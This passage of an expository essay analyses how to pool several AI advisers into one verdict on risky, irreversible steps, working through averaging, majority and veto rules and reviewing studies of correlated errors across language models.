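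*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a published letter, accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of "several misleading statements" and disputed their claim that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the danger. But that problem would be serious for an adviser on irreversible steps. Suppose nine experts put the chance of disaster at 1% and a tenth, who knows of a neglected mechanism, puts it at 30%. A report that gives only the majority's figure would reassure an actor willing to accept a 2% risk. The average of all ten estimates is 3.9%, above that limit, and the tenth expert's reasons might matter more than either figure.

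Defenders of a single adviser can reply that one report can contain many views, since it can include a range of estimates, levels of confidence and a minority opinion. Hulme suggests that voting, structured surveys of experts and minority reports might be the only way for the IPCC to keep its authority. By 2021, the IPCC was assigning low confidence to estimates of whether and how fast Antarctic ice might raise sea levels substantially.

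However, a range can bring back the scatter in estimates that a single adviser was supposed to remove. If the adviser answers "between 1% and 30%", an eager laboratory can quote the lower figure and a cautious one the higher. The adviser would therefore need to publish the full range and also give one verdict, using a rule fixed in advance, such as refusing any step if a credible estimate of its risk exceeds a stated limit. That rule would protect against neglected dangers, but it would also let one pessimistic expert block a good step. Choosing the limit is a political decision, which scientific panels usually leave to governments.

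Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested a different remedy, in which smaller groups, perhaps even competing teams, would write short reports on particular dangers. An authoritative adviser could commission several such independent assessments before answering. The actors would still hear one verdict, but the adviser would have to decide how much weight to give each assessment.

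## The case for pooling diverse advisers into one verdict

Five laboratories might keep five different AI advisers, have each adviser judge a proposed step separately, and bind themselves to one pooled verdict. A rule fixed in advance could set the weight of each assessment, so that nobody could pick a favourite after reading them. One optimistic adviser could then no longer trigger the step on its own, and the group would still benefit from advisers with different flaws.

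Bostrom and colleagues examined a similar approach for groups of decision-makers. In one remedy they compare, everyone shares all their information and acts on the group's best joint estimate. In the 2013 version of their paper, they note that under the model's assumptions this estimate is the average of the individual ones.

### Correlation under separate and pooled advice

Averaging helps less when the advisers' errors are more strongly correlated. Suppose each adviser's errors have a variance of 1, of which r comes from a component common to all the advisers and 1 − r from a component unique to each. Then r is also the correlation between any two advisers' errors.

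Averaging leaves the common component as it was, so it still contributes r to the variance. The separate components partly cancel. Adding up N independent components gives N times the variance of one, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². Together they contribute (1 − r)/N. The two contributions add, and the square root turns the total variance back into a standard deviation:

spread of the average = √(r + (1 − r)/N)

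For five advisers with a correlation of 0.5, the spread of the average error is √(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.77. The panel wrongly approves a step worth −1 if its average error exceeds +1, which is 1.29 times that spread. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of this is 9.8%.

There is no formula this short for five actors who each follow their own adviser. For each possible value of the common component, one has to find the chance that none of the five separate components is large enough to make an actor go ahead, then average these chances. The table gives the chance that the harmful step goes ahead under each arrangement.

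| Error correlation | Each actor follows its own adviser | All follow the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

Correlation has opposite effects in the two columns. A law requiring different models would therefore make this step more likely if each laboratory could follow its own model, but less likely if every laboratory had to follow the average.

Pooling also compares well with a single authoritative adviser. The average of five independent advisers approves the harmful step, or misses an equally good one, 1.3% of the time, compared with 16% for one adviser. For the mix of good and harmful proposals used earlier, the average gain per proposal is 0.28 with one adviser, 0.32 with five advisers whose errors correlate at 0.5, and 0.36 with five independent advisers.

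Adding more advisers of the same kind soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number would approve the harmful step 7.9% of the time, while five advisers with a correlation of 0.2 would approve it 4.8% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which is about human forecasters who defer to AI, similarly argues that switching providers does not restore diversity if biases are correlated across models.

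The calculation also assumes that the advisers are as likely to overrate a step as to underrate it. If all five consistently overrate steps by 0.5 and are otherwise independent, their average approves the harmful step 13% of the time, ten times as often as without the bias (1.3%). That is still much lower than the 84% that results if each actor follows one of these biased advisers alone.

Equal weights can be a mistake too. *Organizational Decision Making*, a mathematical study of how firms evaluate opportunities, finds that delegating to an expert can outperform both voting and averaging. Suppose one adviser's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and two others' have a standard deviation of 2. The expert alone approves the harmful step 2.3% of the time, while the plain average of all three approves it 15% of the time. Weighting each adviser by its accuracy would lower this to 1.7%. But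 that requires knowing which adviser is accurate, and advisers have no track record on a disaster that has never happened.

### Averages, majorities and vetoes

A panel can vote instead of averaging. Each of three independent advisers has a 15.9% chance of wrongly approving the step worth −1. A majority approves it if exactly two are wrong (6.4%) or all three are (0.4%), a total chance of 6.8%. Under a unanimity rule, any adviser can veto the step, so it passes only if all three are wrong. The table compares these rules for the harmful step and for a beneficial step worth +1.

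| Rule for three advisers | Harmful step approved, independent errors | Good step rejected, independent errors | Harmful step approved, correlation 0.5 | Good step rejected, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can approve | 40% | 0.4% | 32% | 3.4% |
| Majority | 6.8% | 6.8% | 12% | 12% |
| Average above zero | 4.2% | 4.2% | 11% | 11% |
| All must approve | 0.4% | 40% | 3.4% | 32% |

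Averaging does slightly better than majority voting because a vote discards how good or bad each adviser thinks the step is. But one faulty or captured adviser can swing an average more easily than a vote. If two advisers value a step at −1 and −0.8 and a third values it at +6, the average is +1.4 and the panel approves, even though a majority would refuse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a majority vote in effect uses the median estimate, which one extreme answer barely moves.

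A veto cuts the risk of approving the harmful step far more than either, but it also rejects two good steps in five. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out when such a trade-off is worthwhile for organisations that choose projects. In their model, members have the same aims but imperfect judgment, and the best rule depends on how common bad projects are, how much they lose, and how often members make each kind of mistake. If the two kinds of mistake are equally likely and a project picked at random would break even, a simple majority is best. The worse the pool of projects, the more members should have to agree.

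The condition for unanimity is easy to apply to the three advisers. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority changes the outcome only when exactly two advisers approve, which happens for 34% of good steps and 6.4% of harmful ones, a ratio of 5.3. If good and harmful steps are equally common, unanimity is therefore worth requiring when a harmful step does at least 5.3 times as much harm as a good step does good, as an irreversible disaster easily could.

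However, the ratio of harm to benefit needed to justify a veto rises steeply with the size of the panel. With five independent advisers, requiring all five to agree is better than tolerating one dissenter only if the harm is at least about 149 times the benefit. The required ratio is lower when the advisers' errors are correlated. For three advisers whose errors correlate at 0.5, a veto beats a majority vote once the harm is a little more than twice the benefit, partly because correlation makes the majority much less reliable.

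Averaging with a stricter threshold can block harmful steps as reliably as a veto while rejecting fewer good ones. If the same three independent advisers approved a step only when their average was above 0.53, they would let the harmful step through 0.4% of the time, the same as with a veto, but would reject 21% of the good steps instead of 40%. A veto is still useful against a danger that only one adviser has noticed. If two advisers value a step at +1 and the third finds a flaw and values it at −1.5, the average is slightly positive, even if the flaw is real and the other two missed it. A panel with a veto would stop.

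A supermajority rule is stricter than a simple majority but looser than a veto. The economist Martin Weitzman proposes one in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015) for cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which is so cheap that a single country could do it. In his simple model, the right majority depends on how harmful too much cooling is relative to too little. If too much is three times as harmful, any increase should need three quarters of the votes and any cut only one quarter. Countries in the model disagree because they want different amounts of cooling, not because they misjudge the same facts, so the model supports matching the majority to the stakes but not any particular threshold for a panel of advisers. The low threshold for a cut would also be useless for a step that nobody can undo.

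Sah and Stiglitz (1984) give a reason not to demand much agreement. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, an earlier paper, they compared chains of approval with systems in which any one unit can approve a project, and judged the conditions that favour the latter more plausible. That may well be right for ordinary business projects, where approving a bad one loses money and missing a good one forgoes a profit. It offers little reassurance when one wrong approval could have permanent effects.

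Sah and Stiglitz also remark that perfect decisions would be easy if evaluating projects cost nothing, because an organisation could add as many evaluators as it liked. AI makes extra evaluations very cheap, but Sah and Stiglitz's result depends on evaluators making independent errors, and asking one model repeatedly does not meet that condition.

### Raising the bar without a panel

Sometimes actors can't pool their judgments, because they don't know who the others are or can't talk to them safely. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists could discover this too, but he could hardly ask them whether to publish without giving the idea away. Bostrom and colleagues recount that he first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic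 bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat.

An actor in such a position can still raise its own threshold for going ahead. The thresholds of 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four come from asking what an actor should believe if its own choice decides the outcome. With two actors, an estimate of 0.54 alone suggests a true value of 0.27, because the model gives equal weight to the estimate and the prior expectation of zero. But the actor's choice matters only if the other actor holds back, which means the other's estimate was below 0.54. Accounting for this lowers the expected value to zero. With more actors, the fact that all the others held back is stronger evidence against the step, so the threshold has to be higher.

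Without these thresholds, four independent actors take the step worth −1 about half the time. A threshold of 1 reduces that to 8.8%, and the actors miss a step worth +1 only 6.3% of the time. Averaging the four estimates would reduce each error rate to 2.3%, but the thresholds require no communication.

These results depend on the assumptions that values and errors follow bell curves, that the errors are independent, and that all the actors know how many of them there are and use the same threshold. In an endnote to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors are likely to have overlapping information and to be unsure how many of them there are, and that including these features would make the model far more complex.

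Shared AI advice would make it especially risky to assume that advisers err independently. Suppose four actors raise their thresholds for acting to 1 without realising that their advisers all make identical errors. They will miss half of all steps worth +1, although a single actor with one of these advisers could have used a threshold of zero. Actors need to know how similar their advisers are even if they never intend to pool the advice.

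The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that fully rational actors would make such an adjustment by themselves. In its example, each scientist receives a fallible sign of whether publishing a dangerous discovery would do good. A scientist with a favourable sign reasons that publishing matters only if everyone else stays silent. If the others are following their own signs, their silence means they all saw bad ones, so the scientist should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, they stay silent whatever they saw, so the scientist can't infer anything from their silence and has only one sign to go on. In the stable solution, each scientist with a favourable sign publishes with some probability below 1. With 15 scientists whose signs are right 75% of the time, and a discovery as likely to be good as bad, that probability is about 15%.

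Under this strategy, the 15 scientists still publish a harmful discovery about 43% of the time, compared with nearly 99% if they all follow their signs. One scientist deciding for everyone would publish it 25% of the time, and a majority vote of all 15 would do so less than 2% of the time. The post concludes that rational actors who don't communicate still perform poorly and can do far better by voting. It cites experiments with juries and a study of federal auctions as evidence that people and firms sometimes make this kind of adjustment, although the juries' group decisions fitted the theory less well than the individual members' behaviour.

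Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that if actors have the same values, the same chance of seeing each piece of evidence and no way to communicate, no single actor can do better by departing from the best strategy they can all share. This gives some reassurance that such a strategy would be stable. Armstrong adds that the actors could plausibly do better if someone could assign them different roles. Choosing one actor to decide for everybody would be one such assignment.

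Bostrom and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for actors who can't communicate, which is that each should act only if they think a majority of those able to act would agree. This works best when people can predict one another's views. It still helps somewhat if they overestimate how many others share their views, provided the most optimistic realise that they are unusually optimistic. A laboratory with access to its rivals' AI systems would have to guess less, because it could ask each system.

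### Binding and advisory verdicts

The calculations for pooled advice assume that every actor obeys the verdict. If four laboratories obey the average of five independent advisers and the fifth follows its own adviser, the chance of the harmful step rises from 1.3% to about 16%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the fifth laboratory, so improving the panel would barely reduce it unless that laboratory also agreed to obey the verdict.

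Partial deference also weakens the verdict, though less obviously. Suppose each of the five laboratories acts on an equal mixture of the pooled average and its own adviser's estimate. The harmful step then goes ahead about 20% of the time, compared with 58% without any pooling. It would go ahead less often if all five obeyed a single adviser no more accurate than their own, even though the panel's estimate is far better than that adviser's.

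It is difficult to make a verdict binding on states. Weitzman imagines an assembly in which countries vote according to population, with an executive to penalise those that disobey and courts to settle disputes, but admits that the proposal is almost surely naive. Binding international votes have very few precedents. In the 2016 response to the curse, Armstrong was more hopeful about informal restraint, at least for familiar problems. Countries negotiating over pollution share their information and estimates as they bargain, and the talks continue until every powerful party at least grudgingly accepts the result. But these negotiations take a long time, and a laboratory with a rival close behind may not wait for them.

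An actor might also keep resubmitting a refused step. If three advisers make fresh, independent errors on each submission, there is about a 57% chance that their average will wrongly approve a step worth −1 at least once in twenty attempts. Asking the same models again would not produce entirely fresh errors, but replacing them with new versions might. A binding rule would therefore need to specify what new evidence an actor must present before the panel reconsiders a step.

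### Who chooses the panel and the rule

Whoever picks the advisers can influence the verdict without changing any adviser's judgment. The obvious panel would consist of the advisers that the five laboratories already use. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to those able to take a step may exclude people who never prepared for the step because they thought it was a bad idea. Leaving them out tilts the vote towards those who favoured the step from the start. Likewise, if the panel has one adviser for each laboratory that built the necessary system, a laboratory that stopped early out of caution has no adviser on it.

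Opening the panel to everyone affected would correct some of this. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against publishing them, while many outsiders might have voted for it. The same voting rule could therefore have forbidden or allowed the leak, depending on who voted. But outsiders can lack information that nobody can safely give them. For example, if everyone affected read a recipe for a deadly virus to decide whether scientists should publish it, the recipe would already be public.

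There is also an argument for excluding some actors. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, each able to alter the global climate. Four agree to obey a majority vote, while the fifth wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. If the fifth nation could vote, it would influence the others' choices without giving anything up, and excluding it might encourage it to accept the rule. But excluding its adviser would discard what that adviser knew. The panel could count the adviser's estimate as evidence while denying the nation any say over membership or voting rules.

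The members should settle the rule before they know which step it will decide. Weitzman suggests fixing the required majority well before the threat is real, when countries might not yet know which side they would be on. Once someone proposes a particular step, a laboratory that expects to win under averaging but lose under a majority vote has a reason to prefer averaging.

### When actors can see the advisers disagree

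Publishing each adviser's vote lets actors check the verdict, but it also shows them every disagreement. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often advisers would disagree on yes-or-no questions. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers are on each side for about 61% of questions. A laboratory that wanted to proceed could usually find two respectable advisers who agreed with it.

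Some loss of confidence after a close vote is reasonable. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. A binding rule could account for this by treating a narrow approval as a refusal, instead of leaving each actor to decide how much the dissent matters. Sasahara and colleagues did not test how people respond to split panels. They assume that people who see more dissent are at least as likely to doubt the majority, and they leave that for experiments to check.

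Unanimous advice is easier to obey but can be misleading. In simulations, advisers with correlated errors split less often than independent advisers and can all be wrong together more often. With the three advisers considered earlier, a correlation of 0.5 makes unanimous approval of the harmful step about eight times as likely. Laboratories might therefore comply most readily with a panel whose members are too alike to correct one another.

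## Whether AI systems from different developers err independently

The case for requiring advisers from different developers depends on their systems making different mistakes. Researchers can test this where they know the right answers, as with exam questions, product descriptions and forecasts that can be checked against what happened. They don't know the right answers for nuclear escalation and similar dangers, so there they can compare models' opinions but cannot count their mistakes.

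### Shared wrong answers

When two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Gradient Institute. That figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers collected by two public leaderboards. It is the average for one of these, Stanford's Helm, which had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Models picking at random among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. The other leaderboard, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Pairs there matched on 42% of their joint errors, against 13% by chance. The models were roughly of the same generation as Meta's Llama 3, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

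Kim and colleagues then estimated which traits go with this agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by nearly 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only about 2 points. But two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models, even if different companies had built them. A rule that only required different developers would therefore have done little to reduce shared errors among the best models on that leaderboard.

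Different brand names also don't guarantee that models err independently. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Accurate advisers with correlated errors can fail together less often than weaker advisers with independent errors, because they make fewer errors overall. Two advisers who are each right 70% of the time and err independently are both wrong on 9% of questions. Two who are each right 95% of the time and make exactly the same mistakes are both wrong on 5%. If the more accurate pair erred independently, both would be wrong on only 0.25% of questions, so correlation still removes most of the benefit of adding a second good adviser.

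Counting matched wrong answers leaves out how often two models are wrong together, and it treats a hesitant answer like a confident one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that covers all the questions and uses the probability each model gives to every option:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

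Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the rate expected of two independent models that put the same average probability on the right answer as the real ones and spread the rest evenly over the wrong answers. Suppose two models each put 70% on the right one of four options, on average. By chance, they would agree 52% of the time, 49% on the right answer and 3% on a wrong one. If their observed agreement is 70%, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would.

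Using probabilities matters when comparing judgments of risk. If one adviser gives a step a 51% chance of being safe and another gives it 49%, they almost agree, but their yes-or-no answers would be opposite. Using a measure based on probabilities, Goel and colleagues again found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable.

They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. The models gave higher marks to those whose errors resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. An adviser asked to check another's work may therefore approve mistakes it would have made itself.

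### The effective number of advisers

The effective number of advisers is how many fully independent advisers would carry as much information as the panel at hand, and it follows from the formula for averaging. Under that formula, the average of n advisers whose errors correlate at r has an error variance of r + (1 − r)/n, while the average of m independent advisers has one of 1/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives:

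m = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/n) = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The panel counts as n independent members when r is 0 and as only one when r is 1. For any r above 0, m approaches 1/r as n grows but never exceeds it.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.18, independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

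All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If they had erred independently, this would have happened less than once. They were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Using models from different developers did little to make their errors independent. Errors correlated only about 0.05 more between models from the same family than between models from different families. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent judges, less than the original nine were worth, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. Rewording the task or adding randomness to the answers changed almost nothing.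 Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Across three tests of this kind, Kohli estimated that ten human judgments were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, while the nine models' judgments were worth 2.2 to 2.5. By the same formula, the human errors correlated at only about 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison probably overstates how independent people's errors are. Kohli drew labels from the pool of answers to each question rather than tracking individual annotators. The same pool supplied the answer key, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct.

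Kohli's correlation of 0.39 is nearly consistent with the 0.6 that Li and Hai estimated for models from different families. Li and Hai estimated the correlation between the models' underlying judgments, while Kohli compared only whether each answer was marked right or wrong, which discards much of the detail. If judgments follow bell curves and each judge errs about a third of the time, an underlying correlation of 0.6 produces a correlation of about 0.4 between the marks.

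The higher figure is the better guide when advisers give numerical estimates of a step's value. Nine advisers whose estimates correlate at 0.6 are about as informative as 1.6 independent ones. In the bell-curve model used for the five laboratories, following their average would mean wrongly approving a step worth −1 about 11% of the time, compared with 16% for a single adviser and 0.1% for nine independent ones.

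### Panels and their best members

A panel equivalent to two independent judges can still be less accurate than one of its members. The effective number of judges assumes that all members are equally accurate, so it measures how much pooling improves on a typical member. Kohli also compared the majority vote with the best single judge and with a simulated majority vote in which the same judges erred independently.

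| Task | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Nine independent judges (simulated) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

The panel barely matched its best member on the first task and was less accurate than that member on the other three. On the first task, removing Gemini raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and removing any one of five other judges also raised it. Giving more weight to accurate judges helped very little. Even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights, accuracy on the first task rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

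However, Kohli could identify the best judge only by looking at the correct answers, which actors facing a new decision would not have. The best judge also changed from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the first set of sentence pairs to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The adviser that does best on one kind of question may not do best on another, and actors who consult a panel at least avoid having to guess which adviser is best.

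A larger panel at Amazon did outperform every one of its members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check whether product descriptions in four languages supported a stated fact, such as a laptop stand's colour. Each model worked with three different sets of instructions, making 21 judges. The majority verdict matched the reference labels for 95.0% of 12,726 products. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36, so the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Varying the models helped more than varying the instructions. A panel of three models, each given one set of instructions, reached 91.8%, while a panel of one model given all three sets reached 89.9%.

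The reference labels favoured the panel, though, because the panel's own votes helped to determine them. A computer had generated each product text together with an intended label. Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without review when the panel agreed with it, which settled 89% of the cases, and an expert decided the rest. An expert also reviewed 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. The judges had been unanimous on 100 of the 400, and none of those labels was overturned.

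Both panels were worth between two and three independent judges, so that number does not explain why one panel beat its best member and the other mostly did not. The way Scarinci and colleagues built their labels may explain part of the difference. The members of the more successful panel may also have been closer in skill, so that counting their votes equally did less harm. Unanimity was also a stronger sign of a correct answer at Amazon, perhaps because a product text usually states the colour plainly, while people often disagree about what a sentence implies. Judging an unprecedented danger is likely to be more like deciding what a sentence implies than like identifying a product's colour.

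### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting is closer to what an adviser on risk would do, because the answer is a probability. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from a public forecasting site, all settled between 2019 and 2025. He defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Because the models might have seen some outcomes in training, Spiro also calculated the average without the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and it was 0.78.

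Spiro's conclusion that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise is too strong, because every forecaster's error includes the part of the outcome that nobody can predict. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening and two perfect forecasters both say 30%. Both have an error of −0.7 if it happens and +0.3 if it doesn't, so their errors correlate perfectly even though neither has misjudged the risk.

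The effect can be large enough to account for Spiro's whole figure. Suppose the unpredictable part of the outcomes has a variance of 0.15, and each forecaster adds independent noise with a variance of 0.04, which corresponds to typical misses of about 20 percentage points. Any two forecasters' errors then share 0.15 of a total variance of 0.19, a correlation of 0.79. Even with no bias in common, their errors would be slightly more correlated than those of the three models.

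Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors correlated at 0.1 to 0.3 in other research. Those figures probably come from a different kind of measurement. With an outcome variance of 0.15, a correlation of 0.3 would require the noise in each person's forecasts to have a variance of 0.35, which is impossible for forecasts between 0 and 1.

The combined forecast of the forecasting site's own users allows a rough correction. Its mean squared error on the same questions was 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If 0.084 is the error nobody could have avoided, and the models' departures from the crowd's forecast were unrelated to the crowd's own errors, then removing that error leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' remaining errors. Some of this correlation may come from news that the crowd had read and the models had not, since each model saw only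 a question's title and background, but shared ignorance damages a pooled verdict as much as shared bias does.

Correlation also misses any error that stays the same from one question to the next, because adding a constant to every forecast doesn't change the correlation. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would still have given a result about 11 points too high. Such a bias could make advice either too cautious or too reckless, depending on how the question is worded. An adviser that leans towards yes would overestimate the danger if asked whether a step will cause a disaster, and overestimate the chance of success if asked whether it will succeed.

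Spiro's models are also several generations old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the best AI systems probably now match superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Evidence from newer models is somewhat more favorable to pooling.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 questions from a prediction market that uses play money. The models ranged from small ones that can run on a personal computer to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Douven used 160 older questions to set each model's weight, then tested the weights on 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended. The weighted forecast was more accurate than any single model or simple averages such as the mean and median. A neural network did no better than a plain weighted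 formula, which suggests that the gain came from the weights. The market beat the models, even when Douven used its price from the date each model's training data ended.

Kohli found almost no benefit from weighting. Douven's models gave probabilities instead of votes and varied more in size than Kohli's, which may have made weighting more useful. In either case, learning the weights requires a set of similar questions with known outcomes, and advisers have no such set for an unprecedented disaster.

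Douven's results also show how old questions can distort comparisons. The leading commercial models appeared 35.8% more accurate than the small ones on the full set of older questions, but 8.9% more accurate on the 94 newer ones, so part of their apparent skill was probably memory. A panel chosen for its record on past events could end up with the models that remember the most.

Metaculus, the site that supplied Spiro's questions, also runs tournaments in which AI forecasting programs, or bots, compete with professional forecasters. It takes the median of each team's yes-or-no forecasts and scores the bots against a team of ten professionals. A score of 0 means the bots did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means they did worse. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse than the small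 ones. Metaculus picked the team members by their results on other questions, so the small teams' slight advantage over the best bot didn't depend on hindsight, but with only 99 questions, chance could have affected the scores a lot.

The summer results were similar. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, up from −20.03 a year earlier and too close to the professionals for the difference to be meaningful. But when Wilson pooled all 274 bots, the score was only −12.08. A panel open to every available adviser would apparently be a mistake, at least if it gave them all equal weight.

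The spring results also suggest that the better bots were not near-copies of each other. Nine of the ten professionals individually ranked above every bot, yet the pooled bots almost matched the pooled professionals. Pooling must have helped the bots more than it helped the professionals, which would be surprising if the bots all made the same mistakes. One of the stronger entries combined several leading models and included Grok because its errors differed from the others'. Grok had also helped most in Aitchison and colleagues' panel.

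### Whether hard questions explain the correlation

Models may fail together simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose every adviser has a 95% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 45% chance of answering a hard one correctly, and that half the questions are easy and half are hard. Suppose also that the advisers err independently on any given question. Each adviser is then right 70% of the time overall. Any two advisers are both wrong on about 15% of questions, compared with the 9% expected if difficulty were ignored, and their errors have a correlation of 0.30.

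Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that much of the evidence for excess agreement depends on ignoring differences in question difficulty. Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study, and the new paper reanalyses data from the same two leaderboards. It uses item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Jo and colleagues count as excess only the correlation that remains after allowing for both. Once they included difficulty, the excess shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

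Their method also accounts for tempting wrong answers, because it estimates a separate difficulty for each option. Kim and colleagues' 33% chance baseline assumes that all three wrong options are equally attractive. If one option attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, independent models that both err would match about 54% of the time, much closer to the observed 60%.

Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the models are independent, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If all the models tend to get the same questions wrong, those questions simply look hard. To show this, they first analysed only OpenAI's models, which seemed almost unrelated even though they probably share much of their design and training. As they added other companies' models, some of which answered the supposedly hard questions correctly, the correlation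 among OpenAI's models appeared. Analysing only similar models can therefore make them look more independent than they are.

The paper also proves that an analyst who allows enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement, so a correlation that vanishes under a very flexible method may still be real. Jo and colleagues advise evaluators to include a varied set of models, to justify in advance what kinds of agreement they will treat as normal, and to check whether their conclusions hold under several reasonable choices.

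Applying this advice to the two leaderboards gave different results. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture. They reach no conclusion about Helm, where the models may be independent once difficulty is taken into account, or may be so alike that their similarity can't be detected from the data.

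Kohli also tested difficulty as an explanation and found that it accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main task, or 13.5% with a finer division of the questions. Kohli called a question hard if people disagreed about it, while Jo and colleagues called it hard if models tended to get it wrong. If people find a question easy but nearly every model gets it wrong, Kohli would therefore count it as a shared failing, while Jo and colleagues would count it as a hard question. Such questions exist, since even where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, Kohli's nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones.

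Shared difficulty, whatever its cause, harms actors who must rely on a pooled verdict. If nine advisers face the mixture of easy and hard questions described above, their majority is almost always right on the easy ones but only 38% of the time on the hard ones, because most advisers are more likely than not to be wrong there. Overall, the majority is right 69% of the time, slightly less often than a single adviser. If every question were equally difficult and each adviser were right 70% of the time, the majority would be right 90% of the time. Item response theory would find no excess correlation among these nine advisers, even though pooling their answers does not improve accuracy.

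Pooling helps if the advisers are at least slightly better than chance on the hard questions. If each adviser gets those right 55% of the time, the majority gets them right 62% of the time and is right on 81% of all questions, compared with 75% for one adviser. That is still far below the 95% the majority would reach if each adviser had a 75% chance of being right on every question. The reason the questions are hard matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since different training data could help if the models haven't learned the relevant evidence, but not if that evidence doesn't exist.

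A panel that rules on irreversible steps would probably see few easy questions, because actors seldom need a panel to settle those. If four in five of its questions were hard and each adviser got the hard ones right 45% of the time, a single adviser would be right 55% of the time overall and a majority vote of nine only 50%.

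## How far AI systems agree when asked about grave risks

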